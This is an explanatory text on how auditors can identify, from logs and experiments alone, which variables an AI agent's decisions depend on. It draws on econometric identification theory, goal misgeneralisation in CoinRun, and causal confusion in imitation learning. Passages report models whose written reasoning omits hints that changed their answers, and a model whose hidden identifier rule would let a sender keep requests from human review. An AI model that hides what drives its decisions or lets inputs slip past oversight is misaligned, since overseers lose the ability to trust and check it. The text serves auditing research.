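# Identifying the state variables an AI agent conditions on from its behaviour alone

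## What does it mean for an agent to condition on a variable?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly takes in a situation and chooses an action, which affects the situation it takes in next. It may answer customers, move money or edit a code base. An auditor has to find out how the agent makes its decisions, and in particular which facts they depend on. For example, the auditor may need to know whether a lending agent responds to an applicant's postcode, or whether a coding agent responds to signs that someone is testing it. Often the auditor cannot look inside the program, or cannot interpret much of what is there, and has to rely on the record of what the agent did.

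Econometricians have long faced the same problem with people. They observe a sequence of choices but not everything the chooser saw, and they want to know what the choices were based on. Much of what they have proved also applies to AI agents, including the results about what cannot be learned from any amount of data.

The question matters in practice because agents can respond to features that nobody thought to check. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) told the model GPT-6 Sol to send about 1% of a series of synthetic customer requests to human review, choosing at random and without regard to content. In one batch of 1,008 requests it chose 17, or 1.7%, which would probably satisfy anyone who checked only the rate. But each request carried a random 128-bit identifier, and all 17 chosen requests were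 among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. A sender who knew this rule and could choose the identifier could have kept any request from human review.

### Policies, runs and behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can face, written π(a | s) for action a in situation s. The situation includes everything the agent receives at the moment of choice, such as the request, its standing instructions and any records it has looked up, as well as whatever it remembers from earlier. Rawat and Rust (2026) define the term similarly in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and warn that economists ordinarily use "policy" to mean taxes, regulations and other acts of government.

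There are two reasons to describe an agent's choices with probabilities. First, language models usually sample their output, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Second, even a perfectly regular response to a fact looks random to an observer who lacks that fact. In the standard economic model, a decision-maker who always takes the best action generally has no reason to randomise, yet real choices look random. Rawat and Rust describe how econometricians explain this by assuming that the person saw more of the situation than the data contain.

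A trajectory, or run, is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in one session. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) describes the limits of even a flawless record for small control policies. Replaying a log can confirm that the agent took the logged actions, but it does not explain them. Summaries of a log can also mislead. Liu reduced the logs of independently trained policies to condition–action rules, and the rule sets overlapped substantially, but on new states the policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what chance would give.

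An auditor working from "behaviour alone" can read logs of what the agent did, and can also write the agent's inputs, change one field and run the agent again, as Ezaki and colleagues did. The auditor does not use the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an output) or its own explanations, including any reasoning it writes out before it acts.

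### The definition

A policy π conditions on a variable Z if some action a has different probabilities, π(a | s) ≠ π(a | s′), in two situations s and s′ that differ only in the value of Z. Z is then a state variable of the agent.

An auditor can show that a policy conditions on Z with a single pair of situations, but has to check every pair to show that it ignores Z. For example, an agent might use an account's age only when the refund exceeds $500, and any number of tests with smaller refunds would miss this. Any difference in probability counts as conditioning, even 0.90 versus 0.89, though an auditor may not care about one that small. Some facts also cannot vary alone. Nobody can change a customer's date of birth while holding the customer's age on a given day fixed, so the two have to be treated as one variable.

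Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, use a working version of the same idea. They ask a model a question with a hint attached, such as an answer suggested by the user, and then ask the same question four more times without the hint. When the model gives the hinted answer the first time, they class the hint as influential if that answer appears at most once in the four repeats, and as non-influential if it appears three or four times. They leave the case unscored if it appears twice. This test separates answers that depend on the hint from answers that merely agree with it, but it is coarser than the definition above. For example, a hint that raises the probability of an answer from 0.75 to 0.95 changes the policy, yet the test would class it as non-influential about three times in four.

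### A refund agent

Consider an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. Each session concerns one customer, and the agent either approves each request or escalates it to a human. The customer's account has a flag that stays either on or off for the whole session. The agent approves a request with probability 0.9 when the flag is on and 0.3 when it is off, and each decision is a separate draw. The agent ignores the customer's region, so its whole policy fits in a table with four rows.

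| Flag | Region | Probability of approval | Probability of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | North | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| On | South | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Off | North | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Off | South | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The flag is on in 80% of northern sessions and 20% of southern ones. The auditor's log includes the region and the agent's decisions but not the flag. The flag is therefore a hidden variable, meaning one that the agent conditions on but that is missing from the log.

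By the definition, the flag is a state variable and region is not. Turning the flag off in either region lowers the probability of approval from 0.9 to 0.3, while changing the region with the flag fixed leaves it unchanged. Region still predicts the agent's decisions because most northern customers have the flag on. The log will therefore show more approvals in the north, and an auditor who has only the log could easily conclude that the agent favours northerners. How well a variable predicts decisions depends on which situations arose and how often, whereas conditioning depends on what the agent would do if one fact changed, even if that change never occurred.

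### Knowing, using and saying

A model can also represent a fact internally without acting on it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a text maze with walls, a key and a locked door. In three of the failures they examined, the model correctly reported, in answer to a separate query, that a direction was blocked, yet chose that direction.

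The same problem arises when researchers look inside models. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept off the activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, split the activations into separate features and deleted small groups of them. When they deleted 16 features that the probe weighted heavily and to which the model's output was also sensitive, the model's true-or-false answer flipped on 13% of statements. Deleting 16 features that ranked high only for the probe flipped the answer on 6%, and deleting random features flipped it on 1%. The first two groups differed only in degree, but the result shows that a successful probe does not prove that the model conditions on what the probe reads.

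An agent's stated reasons are also distinct from the variables it conditions on. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. In one experiment it discusses, researchers planted an answer in the prompt, and the models usually adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Newer models do not do much better. Zhou and colleagues asked eleven frontier models to state what their answers had relied on, and scored the statements against the removal test. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Most of them did not mention suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini instead over-reported, crediting the user's suggestion in 71% of the cases where it had mattered and 65% of those where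 it had not.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs graded on attributes like efficacy and safety, and fitted a simple statistical rule to the choices. The rule predicted about 80% of new choices, but the attribute it identified as most important matched the one the model named only 61% of the time. Some of that mismatch may come from errors in the rule, which is only an estimate of what drove the choices.

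An agent's testimony can nonetheless be informative. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning instilled known preferences in GPT-4o, so that the model's reports could be compared with the right answer. The weights the model reported giving to different attributes correlated at 0.54 with the weights that guided its decisions. But to find out when an agent's testimony is informative, an auditor still has to compare it with the agent's behaviour.

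### What unlimited data would show

Whether an endless log would be enough for the auditor of the refund agent to discover the flag is a question about identification, a term the economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced in 1949. Manski (2022) explains in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* that Koopmans proposed imagining that the researcher knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can supply, and asking what could be inferred from it. Any uncertainty that would remain is a problem of identification, while the uncertainty that comes from having a finite sample is a problem of estimation. More observations reduce estimation error, but resolving a failure of identification requires stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

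In a classic example from economics, Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve, because demand had shifted from year to year and the recorded prices and quantities had traced out supply. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, credits Wright with being the first to recognise this identification problem, and defines identification in general terms. Let φ stand for everything that unlimited data of the available kind would reveal, and θ for what the researcher wants to know. Two values of θ are observationally equivalent if the same φ could arise under either, and θ is identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent.

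θ is partially identified when the data exclude some of its values but leave more than one possible. *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) cautions that a prediction can be close to the truth even when nothing has established that the data determine the answer. An auditor might therefore guess an agent's state variables correctly without having shown that the data identify them.

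For the auditor, θ is the policy, or just the list of variables it conditions on. What goes into φ depends on the log and on which experiments the auditor can run. If the log records only the region and one decision from each session, a second agent that ignores the flag could produce exactly the same distribution of data by approving northern requests at one fixed rate and southern requests at a lower one, provided the rates are suitable. The two agents are then observationally equivalent, and more sessions of that kind would not distinguish them. A log with several decisions from each session gives a different φ, which may reveal the flag because decisions in the same session share it.

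By contrast, Ezaki and colleagues resolved an estimation problem just by collecting new data of the same general kind. In an early batch of 1,008 requests, they noticed that GPT-6 Sol had also picked 4 of the 13 requests whose identifiers ended in a low number, and they wondered whether this was a second rule. On fresh requests built to test this, the model picked only 3 of 48, too few to meet the criterion they had set beforehand.

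Lewbel argues that identification, even in an experiment, always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data arise. These can include mundane assumptions, such as an auditor's assumption that the log records actions correctly and that the vendor did not replace the agent halfway through.

### The recoding limit

Suppose the auditor has all the evidence that behaviour could provide, which is the exact probability of each action in every situation the agent can face. The auditor can then group together the situations that have the same action probabilities. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) studies this grouping for systems whose output depends only on the current input. No other grouping of the inputs predicts the output better, and none that predicts it equally well is simpler. The philosopher Wesley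 Salmon had arrived at essentially the same construction decades earlier, in work on scientific explanation. For the refund agent, the four rows of the table form two groups, one for each setting of the flag, and region makes no difference.

Behaviour can determine the groups but not their labels. *Computational Mechanics* contains the corresponding theorem for processes that unfold in time: any other set of states that predicts as well and is as simple must match the original one-to-one, apart from histories that have probability zero. For example, an agent that opens a vent when the temperature passes 30 degrees Celsius behaves identically to one that opens it when the temperature passes 86 degrees Fahrenheit. More generally, let f be any one-to-one recoding of Z, and let a second agent work from f(Z) with π₂(a | f(z)) = π₁(a | z). The two agents then act alike in every situation, so they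 are observationally equivalent under every possible experiment. For the same reason, Ezaki and colleagues present their rules as hypotheses about behaviour and make no claim about the models' internal algorithms. The same requests can end up in review whether GPT-6 Sol treats the identifier as a fraction of its range or uses its leading digits.

A single group can contain cases that the agent treats alike for different reasons. If the refund agent also approved every request under $5 with probability 0.9, those requests would be in the same group as the flagged accounts, even though they share only that approval probability. The auditor would have to vary the amount and the flag separately to see that both matter.

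This limit applies only to variables that cannot be changed separately. Suppose that, in every session so far, the flag has been on exactly when the customer pays by card. The log does not show which of the two the agent responds to. But they are different facts, so an auditor who can flag the account of a customer who pays by bank transfer can find out. No such test can distinguish a flag stored as 1 or 0 from the same flag stored as "yes" or "no", because setting one sets the other.

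## What can logs show when every relevant variable was recorded?

Suppose the shop adds the refund agent's flag, which was missing from the auditor's log, so that the log contains everything the agent uses. This is about the easiest case an auditor could hope for, but some questions about the agent remain open.

### Reading the policy off the log

Let x stand for the recorded facts of a situation and u for everything the log omits. The conditional choice probability P(a | x) is the probability of action a among situations with the same x, and an auditor can estimate it by counting. In general it averages the policy over the omitted facts:

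P(a | x) = Σᵤ π(a | x, u) P(u | x)

If the agent ignores everything in u, then π(a | x, u) is the same for every u, so the average P(a | x) equals the policy π(a | x). Unlimited data would therefore reveal the policy at every x that occurs in the log, a set called the log's support. The log contains no decisions for any x outside this set.

Suppose the log holds one decision from each of 10,000 sessions, half of them northern. The agent's probabilities then lead us to expect these approvals:

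| | Flag on | Flag off | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3,600 of 4,000 (90%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 3,900 of 5,000 (78%) |
| South | 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 1,200 of 4,000 (30%) | 2,100 of 5,000 (42%) |

The last column shows a gap of 36 points between the regions. The gap disappears among customers with the same flag, while the flag makes a difference of 60 points within each region. The agent therefore uses the flag, and region was only a proxy for it.

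Statisticians call this a test of conditional independence. Let Z be the variable in question and W all the other recorded variables. If the agent ignores Z, then P(a | z, w) = P(a | z′, w) for every action a and all values z, z′ and w, so the auditor compares action rates across values of Z while holding W fixed. W should include only facts settled before the agent decided. Some logs also contain consequences of the decision, such as a ticket number that the shop's software issues whenever the agent escalates. Comparing approval rates among requests with a ticket number would be useless, because the agent escalated all of them.

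### Features that always occur together

Holding W fixed only helps if Z still varies. For each w at which the auditor wants to test Z, the log must contain at least two values of Z. Consider again the shop where the flag has so far been on exactly when the customer pays by card. The log fills only half of this table of approval probabilities:

| | Card | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Flag on | 0.9 | no data |
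| Flag off | no data | 0.3 |

An agent that follows only the flag has 0.9 in the top right cell and 0.3 in the bottom left, and one that follows only the payment method has the reverse. If the agent approves readily only when the flag is on and the customer pays by card, both cells contain 0.3. These agents are observationally equivalent, as is any other agent with 0.9 and 0.3 in the filled cells. But an agent that ignored both features would have the same probability in every cell, so this one must use the flag, the payment method or both.

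Now suppose some flagged customers start paying by bank transfer, and the agent approves 90% of their requests. Comparing them with the unflagged customers who pay the same way shows that the agent uses the flag. Among flagged customers, the agent also appears to ignore the payment method. The bottom left cell, for unflagged card payments, is still empty, so the agent might use the payment method for unflagged customers.

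### The coin at the end of the level

Developers can run into the same gap when they train an agent by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching certain outcomes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that went to the coin and one that just went right would have earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It still played competently but pursued the wrong goal, a failure they call goal misgeneralisation.

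Even "the end of the level" was ambiguous, because there was always a wall there. The researchers made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept moving right, so it was not heading for the wall. In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it usually followed colour rather than shape. In both cases, the researchers learned what the agent was using by testing a combination of features that had not occurred in training.

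A success rate alone can fail to show which variables an agent conditions on. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the coin in 59.13% of randomised levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's success rate is little evidence that it sought the coin. It was probably just better at avoiding monsters and lava, and when it missed a coin, it kept moving to the right.

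Langosco and colleagues relate their result to work by Amin and Singh on inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Some uncertainty about the reward is permanent. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change any of the agent's decisions, just as recoding the refund agent's flag doesn't. The rest lasts only until the agent meets a situation where the candidate rewards would lead to different actions.

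How much variation an agent needs in training is a separate question from how much an auditor needs in a log. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner's location until the cheese was spread over quite a large area in training.

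Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a little variation may not be enough. Suppose total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, and pursuing the proxy lowers the agent's reward in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere then falls at most 0.01 short of the best possible average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may well produce that agent. They propose training instead on the levels where the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible play. If the agent ignores the cheese, those are levels where the cheese has moved. They prove that this objective rules out goal misgeneralisation if training comes close enough to achieving it. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind did better than standard training but sometimes still failed.

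*The International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralisation, though researchers now run larger studies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and tries to predict from the pipeline what an agent will pursue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies the argument to honesty. If engineers train a model on labels that are always correct, it may learn to give correct answers or to give the answers the engineers would have given. Both policies are optimal on the training data, and an auditor cannot tell from a log of the same situations which one the model has.

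### Causal confusion

In imitation learning, a program receives a log of an expert's situations and actions, and learns to predict the actions so that it can later act in the expert's place. This puts it in much the same position as an auditor. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the log almost perfectly, but when the program drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so the rule never makes it start braking.

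They tested this on two standard control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and three Atari games. In each, one program received the ordinary observations and another also received the expert's previous action. Both learned to predict held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the programs acted on their own, the one with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match the other or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

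Wang and colleagues had found the same thing in a driving simulator, in results that De Haan and colleagues reproduce. They trained one program with the car's recent path and one without. Choosing the program that fitted the log better would have meant choosing the worse driver. The program with the path predicted held-out actions better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989, but it scored 144.92 for distance driven, against 268.95, and averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38.

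A conditional-independence test did not solve the problem either. In MountainCar, de Haan and colleagues measured how much information each variable carried about the expert's action, first on its own and then with the previous situation and action held fixed. On their own, the two variables the expert used carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the one it ignored carried 0.654. With the previous situation and action held fixed, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the two it used and 0.027 for the one it ignored, all so low that the test would have indicated that the expert used none of them.

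The log contained every variable but lacked support. In MountainCar, the previous situation and action determine the current situation, so the current situation cannot vary once the past is fixed. Auditors will probably meet this problem often. For example, an account balance follows from the account's past transactions, so if the log contains all of them, no two customers with the same transactions will have different balances. To find out whether an agent reads the balance or adds up the transactions, someone has to show it a balance that does not match the transactions. De Haan and colleagues also ran experiments. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ possible sets that the expert might use, but they found the right set in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of episodes by trying out candidate policies.

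More recent work deals with robots that learn from camera images. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot could learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and this would work in every demonstration. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a search for the relevant features into the learning program. The modified program performed better than the standard one, but it turned each image into 153,600 numbers, far too many to try every subset. *What Matters, When?* (2026) also examines when in a task a misleading cue changes what the robot does, since a robot can attend to the wrong object for a while without consequence.

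### Why agreement proves little

The imitators in these experiments agreed with the expert on nearly every held-out decision while relying on something the expert ignored. Testing on held-out data does not reveal this, because that data is missing the same combinations of values as the rest of the log. In the shop where flag and card go together, an agent that follows the flag and an agent that follows the card have identical approval rates on every logged request, however large the log is. Their approval rates would differ only on requests that have one without the other, and the log contains none.

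Agreement rates are also hard to interpret when agents choose partly at random. On flagged accounts, two exact copies of the refund agent reach the same decision 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A program that approves everything uses no variables, yet it would agree with the refund agent on 90% of these accounts, more often than an exact copy does. Conversely, an agent that approves 30% of flagged requests and 90% of the others uses exactly the same variable as the refund agent but usually disagrees with it.

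The categories used to compare policies can also make them seem more alike than they are. Liu sorted the situations of a pole-balancing task into 256 coarse cells and found that the rules extracted from independently trained policies agreed almost perfectly, at 0.999 on average, even though the policies' actions on new states matched only about as often as chance. Liu attributed the high agreement to the coarseness of the cells.

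A better comparison focuses on situations where the two policies would have different action probabilities if they used different variables. If the log contains no such situations, the auditor has to create some.

### How many decisions it takes

So far the log could be as long as necessary. Real logs end, and an auditor may have too few decisions even in cells that are not empty. Suppose an agent takes some action about half the time, and the auditor wants to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between requests with a certain feature and requests without it. The usual standard is a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real difference of that size 80% of the time. The number of decisions needed in each group is approximately

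n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ² = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

where p = 0.5 is the action rate, δ = 0.05 is the difference, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%.

That is manageable for one comparison. But twenty yes-or-no features make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cells, and giving each cell 1,570 decisions would take about 1.65 billion decisions, even if every combination were equally common. If the features varied independently, the auditor could ignore nineteen of them and compare 1,570 decisions where the twentieth is present with 1,570 where it is absent. But features in real logs are usually correlated, as region and flag are.

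Even an imperfect correlation between two variables reduces the data available to separate their effects. In the log of 10,000 sessions, an auditor can test whether region matters for unflagged customers by comparing 1,000 northern sessions with 4,000 southern ones, which is enough to detect a difference of about 4.5 percentage points. If the flag were on in 99% of northern sessions and 1% of southern ones, only 50 unflagged northern sessions would remain, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 18 percentage points.

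An effect can also be hard to detect because it is averaged over many requests. If a feature changes the action rate by 5 percentage points in only one request in ten, the average difference is half a point, and detecting that takes about 157,000 decisions per group. Testing many features also raises the risk of false alarms. If an auditor runs independent tests on twenty features at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if the agent ignores all twenty. Dividing the 5% among the tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but detecting a 5-point average difference then takes about 2,990 decisions per group.

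Most analysts avoid these numbers by assuming a formula. In a logistic regression, each feature adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of the action:

log[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₂₀x₂₀

The auditor now has 21 numbers to estimate instead of more than a million, but the formula cannot describe an agent that uses one feature only when another is present. Adding a term for every pair of features would bring the count to 211, and the formula would still miss rules that involve three features.

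If three of the four cells in the flag-and-card table have data, the formula also supplies a value for the fourth, but this value is an assumption. If only two opposite cells have data, the formula cannot fill the other two, because the data determine only the sum of the coefficients for flag and card, and any split between them fits equally well.

### Variables that hardly ever repeat

Refund amounts vary by the cent, so few requests in a log will share the exact amount. An auditor who wants to hold the amount fixed while varying the account's age therefore has almost nothing to compare. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that, without further assumptions, this problem has no solution when the variable held fixed is continuous.

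If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which the agent ignores Z, then for every continuous distribution in which the agent uses Z, it detects this at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. The test is therefore no better than flagging agents at random 5% of the time. Only W has to be continuous, so the theorem also covers agents that can only approve or escalate. This limit does not apply to tests of ordinary independence, where an auditor can shuffle one variable and see whether the association disappears.

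*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of W plus independent noise. The two are independent given W, because that digit accounts for their whole relationship. But nobody would think to check the thirtieth digit, so the quantities look strongly related and W looks irrelevant.

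Shah and Peters hide information in the same way in their proof. Applied to an agent, the proof starts with a distribution in which the action depends on Z even when W is fixed. It then rounds Z and writes the digits into W, far beyond the decimal point. This barely changes W, so the test gives almost the same results. But the new W contains the rounded Z, so the action no longer depends on the rounded Z once W is fixed. Concluding that the agent uses Z is now a false alarm, so a test that detected the original dependence more than 5% of the time also gives false alarms more than 5% of the time on the altered distribution. Adding a little noise keeps all the variables continuous.

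Strictly speaking, the theorem does not apply to a log that records amounts in whole cents. The auditor could compare action rates at each exact amount, but this would help little in practice because most amounts would have one decision or none.

Many practical tests meet a weaker condition than the one Shah and Peters require. For each distribution in which the agent ignores Z, the false-alarm rate must eventually settle at 5% or below, with no limit on how long this may take. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, showed that the weaker condition helps, but that any test meeting it will still hardly ever detect some agents that use Z, however long the log. Sutherland also constructed a test that always does at least slightly better than chance and that becomes certain, as the log grows, to detect any dependence above a threshold the auditor chooses.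 This may suit an auditor who does not care about tiny effects, but nobody can say in advance how much data the test needs.

The auditor can learn more by assuming that similar values of W lead to similar behaviour. The auditor can then sort decisions into bins of similar W, shuffle Z within each bin, and check whether Z is more strongly associated with behaviour in the real data than in the shuffled data. The bins have to be narrow. Suppose the agent looks only at the amount and escalates large refunds, and older accounts tend to request larger ones. Within a bin from $0 to $100, older accounts will still have more escalations, so the agent will seem to use the account's age. Narrower bins reduce this error but contain fewer decisions each. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) found in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* that bins can hold as few as two decisions without much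 loss of power, provided behaviour changes smoothly with W.

Even if the agent behaves smoothly, the auditor needs more data than usual. In an ordinary comparison, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many decisions. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) showed that when W is a single continuous variable and both Z and the action are discrete, the smallest dependence a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of decisions. Detecting a dependence half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as many decisions. Agents also do not always behave smoothly. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed abruptly at a cutoff in the identifier.

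Shah and Peters suggest using regression instead. The auditor predicts Z from W, predicts the action from W, and checks whether the errors of the two predictions are correlated. The test is reliable if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of log entries, n, grows. It can miss an effect that is positive for some values of W and negative for others, because the two may cancel.

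He et al. trace many of the failures of such tests in practice to the predictions. If both predictions leave out some of W's influence, that influence remains in both sets of errors and makes them correlated. In the refund example, a poor model of how the amount affects escalation could lead an auditor to report that the agent treats older accounts worse, when the agent uses only the amount.

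## How do economists model choices that depend on things the observer cannot see?

Most logs leave out something the agent uses, as the auditor's first log of the refund agent left out the flag. Economists usually model such missing facts as a random quantity. The standard version of this method comes from a study of bus engines.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Older engines cost more to run and were more likely to fail on the road, but a replacement cost about $8,000. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used ten years of monthly odometer readings and replacement records to infer what Zurcher based his decisions on.

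Zurcher replaced engines at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300. If he had looked only at mileage and minimised his expected long-run costs, he would have replaced every engine once it passed a certain mileage and none before. Rust concluded that mileage was probably only one of the things Zurcher considered.

Rust put the missing information into the decision problem. He objected to adding a random error to the cutoff rule because it would be inconsistent: Zurcher would always make the best choice in the theory but randomly depart from it in the statistics. In Rust's model, the state is a pair (x, e), where x is what the records show, here the mileage, and e is a shock that only Zurcher sees. The shock contains one number e(a) for each action a, which is added to that action's payoff this month. For example, e(keep) might be very negative when a failed part sends the bus to the shop,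 and very positive when a driver reports that the bus is running smoothly. The value of e(replace) might be very negative when all the service bays are full.

Let r(x, a) be the part of the payoff, or reward, that depends on recorded facts. The value V of being in a given state then satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that may follow it:

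V(x, e) = maxₐ { r(x, a) + e(a) + β E[V(x′, e′) | x, e, a] }

Here x′ and e′ are next month's state, E is an expected value, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If β were 0, Zurcher would care only about the current month.

### From choice probabilities to values

The last term of this equation is a problem, because the future could depend on the shock in any way at all. Rust removed the difficulty with a conditional independence assumption:

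p(x′, e′ | x, e, a) = q(e′ | x′) p(x′ | x, a)

This means that, given next month's mileage, this month's shock provides no information about next month's shock, and that this month's shock affects next month's mileage only through the action. Rust described the shocks as noise superimposed on the recorded variables, and admitted that the assumption is strong.

Under this assumption the expected future depends only on x and a, so each action has a value that does not involve the current shock:

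Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + β E[V(x′, e′) | x, a]

The agent takes the action with the highest Q(x, a) + e(a). If the shocks are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail, averaging over them gives the logit formula, which machine learning researchers call softmax:

P(a | x) = exp Q(x, a) / Σ_b exp Q(x, b)

Economists chose the Gumbel distribution largely for convenience. As Rawat and Rust note, normally distributed shocks lead to no such simple formula.

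Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the relationship can be run backwards. Dividing one action's probability by another's and taking logarithms gives

log[P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = Q(x, a) − Q(x, b)

An observer can estimate the left-hand side by counting, which gives the differences in action values without knowing the reward or solving the Bellman equation. If the refund agent's log includes the flag, approving is worth log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 more than escalating when the flag is on, and 0.85 less when it is off, since log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. Region changes neither number. In this model, a variable enters the policy exactly when it changes one of these differences.

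### When the missing facts are not noise

The assumption about memory lets an observer treat everything unrecorded as noise. It fails in the refund agent's log if the flag is again removed but several decisions from each session are kept. The agent approves 78% of northern requests. If the missing facts had no memory, that rate would be the same whether the previous decision was an approval or an escalation. Instead, it is 85% after an approval and 52% after an escalation, because the flag stays the same throughout a session and the earlier decision gives a clue about it. An auditor who trusted the assumption would wrongly conclude that the agent takes its own previous decision into account. The same pattern can help reveal a persistent hidden variable, but only if the auditor allows for one.

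Missing facts can mislead an auditor even without memory. Rust's assumption lets the distribution of the shocks vary with x, but the logit formula above requires it to be the same for every x. In the refund log it differs by region, because the flag is on more often in the north. With one decision per session, the log odds of approval are 1.27 in the north and −0.32 in the south. An auditor who applied the formula would report that a northern address adds 1.59 to the value of approving, even though the address has no effect on that value.

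The assumption also fails if a missing fact affects what happens next. Suppose an agent escalates angry messages, the log omits their tone, and angry customers tend to send more requests. In the log, escalations will seem to cause repeat requests, when anger causes both. An auditor who tries to infer the agent's goals from this log will start with a mistaken view of what its actions do.

The shocks in Rust's own data may have been correlated across buses. A referee pointed out that a shortage of service bays would delay work on several buses at once. Rust agreed but expected this to matter less than any failure of the conditional independence assumption. Economists now have methods that allow shocks to be correlated over time, though Rawat and Rust describe these methods as computationally burdensome.

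### Hidden facts or deliberate randomness?

Machine learning researchers arrived at the same model through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a reward from someone's behaviour, usually so that developers can train an agent to pursue it. The largest published real-world application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route.

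The maximum-entropy version of this method explains irregular choices without hidden facts. It assumes that the agent and the observer see the same facts, and that the agent chooses partly at random because its objective includes a bonus for entropy. The entropy, H = −Σₐ π(a | x) log π(a | x), is larger when the agent spreads its choices more evenly.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model are equivalent. The proof depends on log Σₐ exp Q(x, a). In the economists' model, this is the expected value of the best action when each action receives an independent Gumbel shock with mean zero. In the maximum-entropy model, it is the highest sum of expected value and entropy the agent can achieve. The two Bellman equations are therefore identical, provided the shocks and the entropy bonus are on the same scale, and the models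 give the same action values, policy and distribution of trajectories.

An auditor cannot tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is responding to unrecorded facts that are drawn afresh at every step or flipping a weighted coin. The difference matters because there are hidden state variables to identify only in the first case.

### Why the reward stays ambiguous

The choice probabilities do not contain enough information to identify which variables the agent's reward depends on. The refund agent has two actions in each of four combinations of flag and region, so its reward consists of eight numbers, but its policy contains only four independent probabilities.

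To see what is missing, take any function h of the recorded state and define a new reward:

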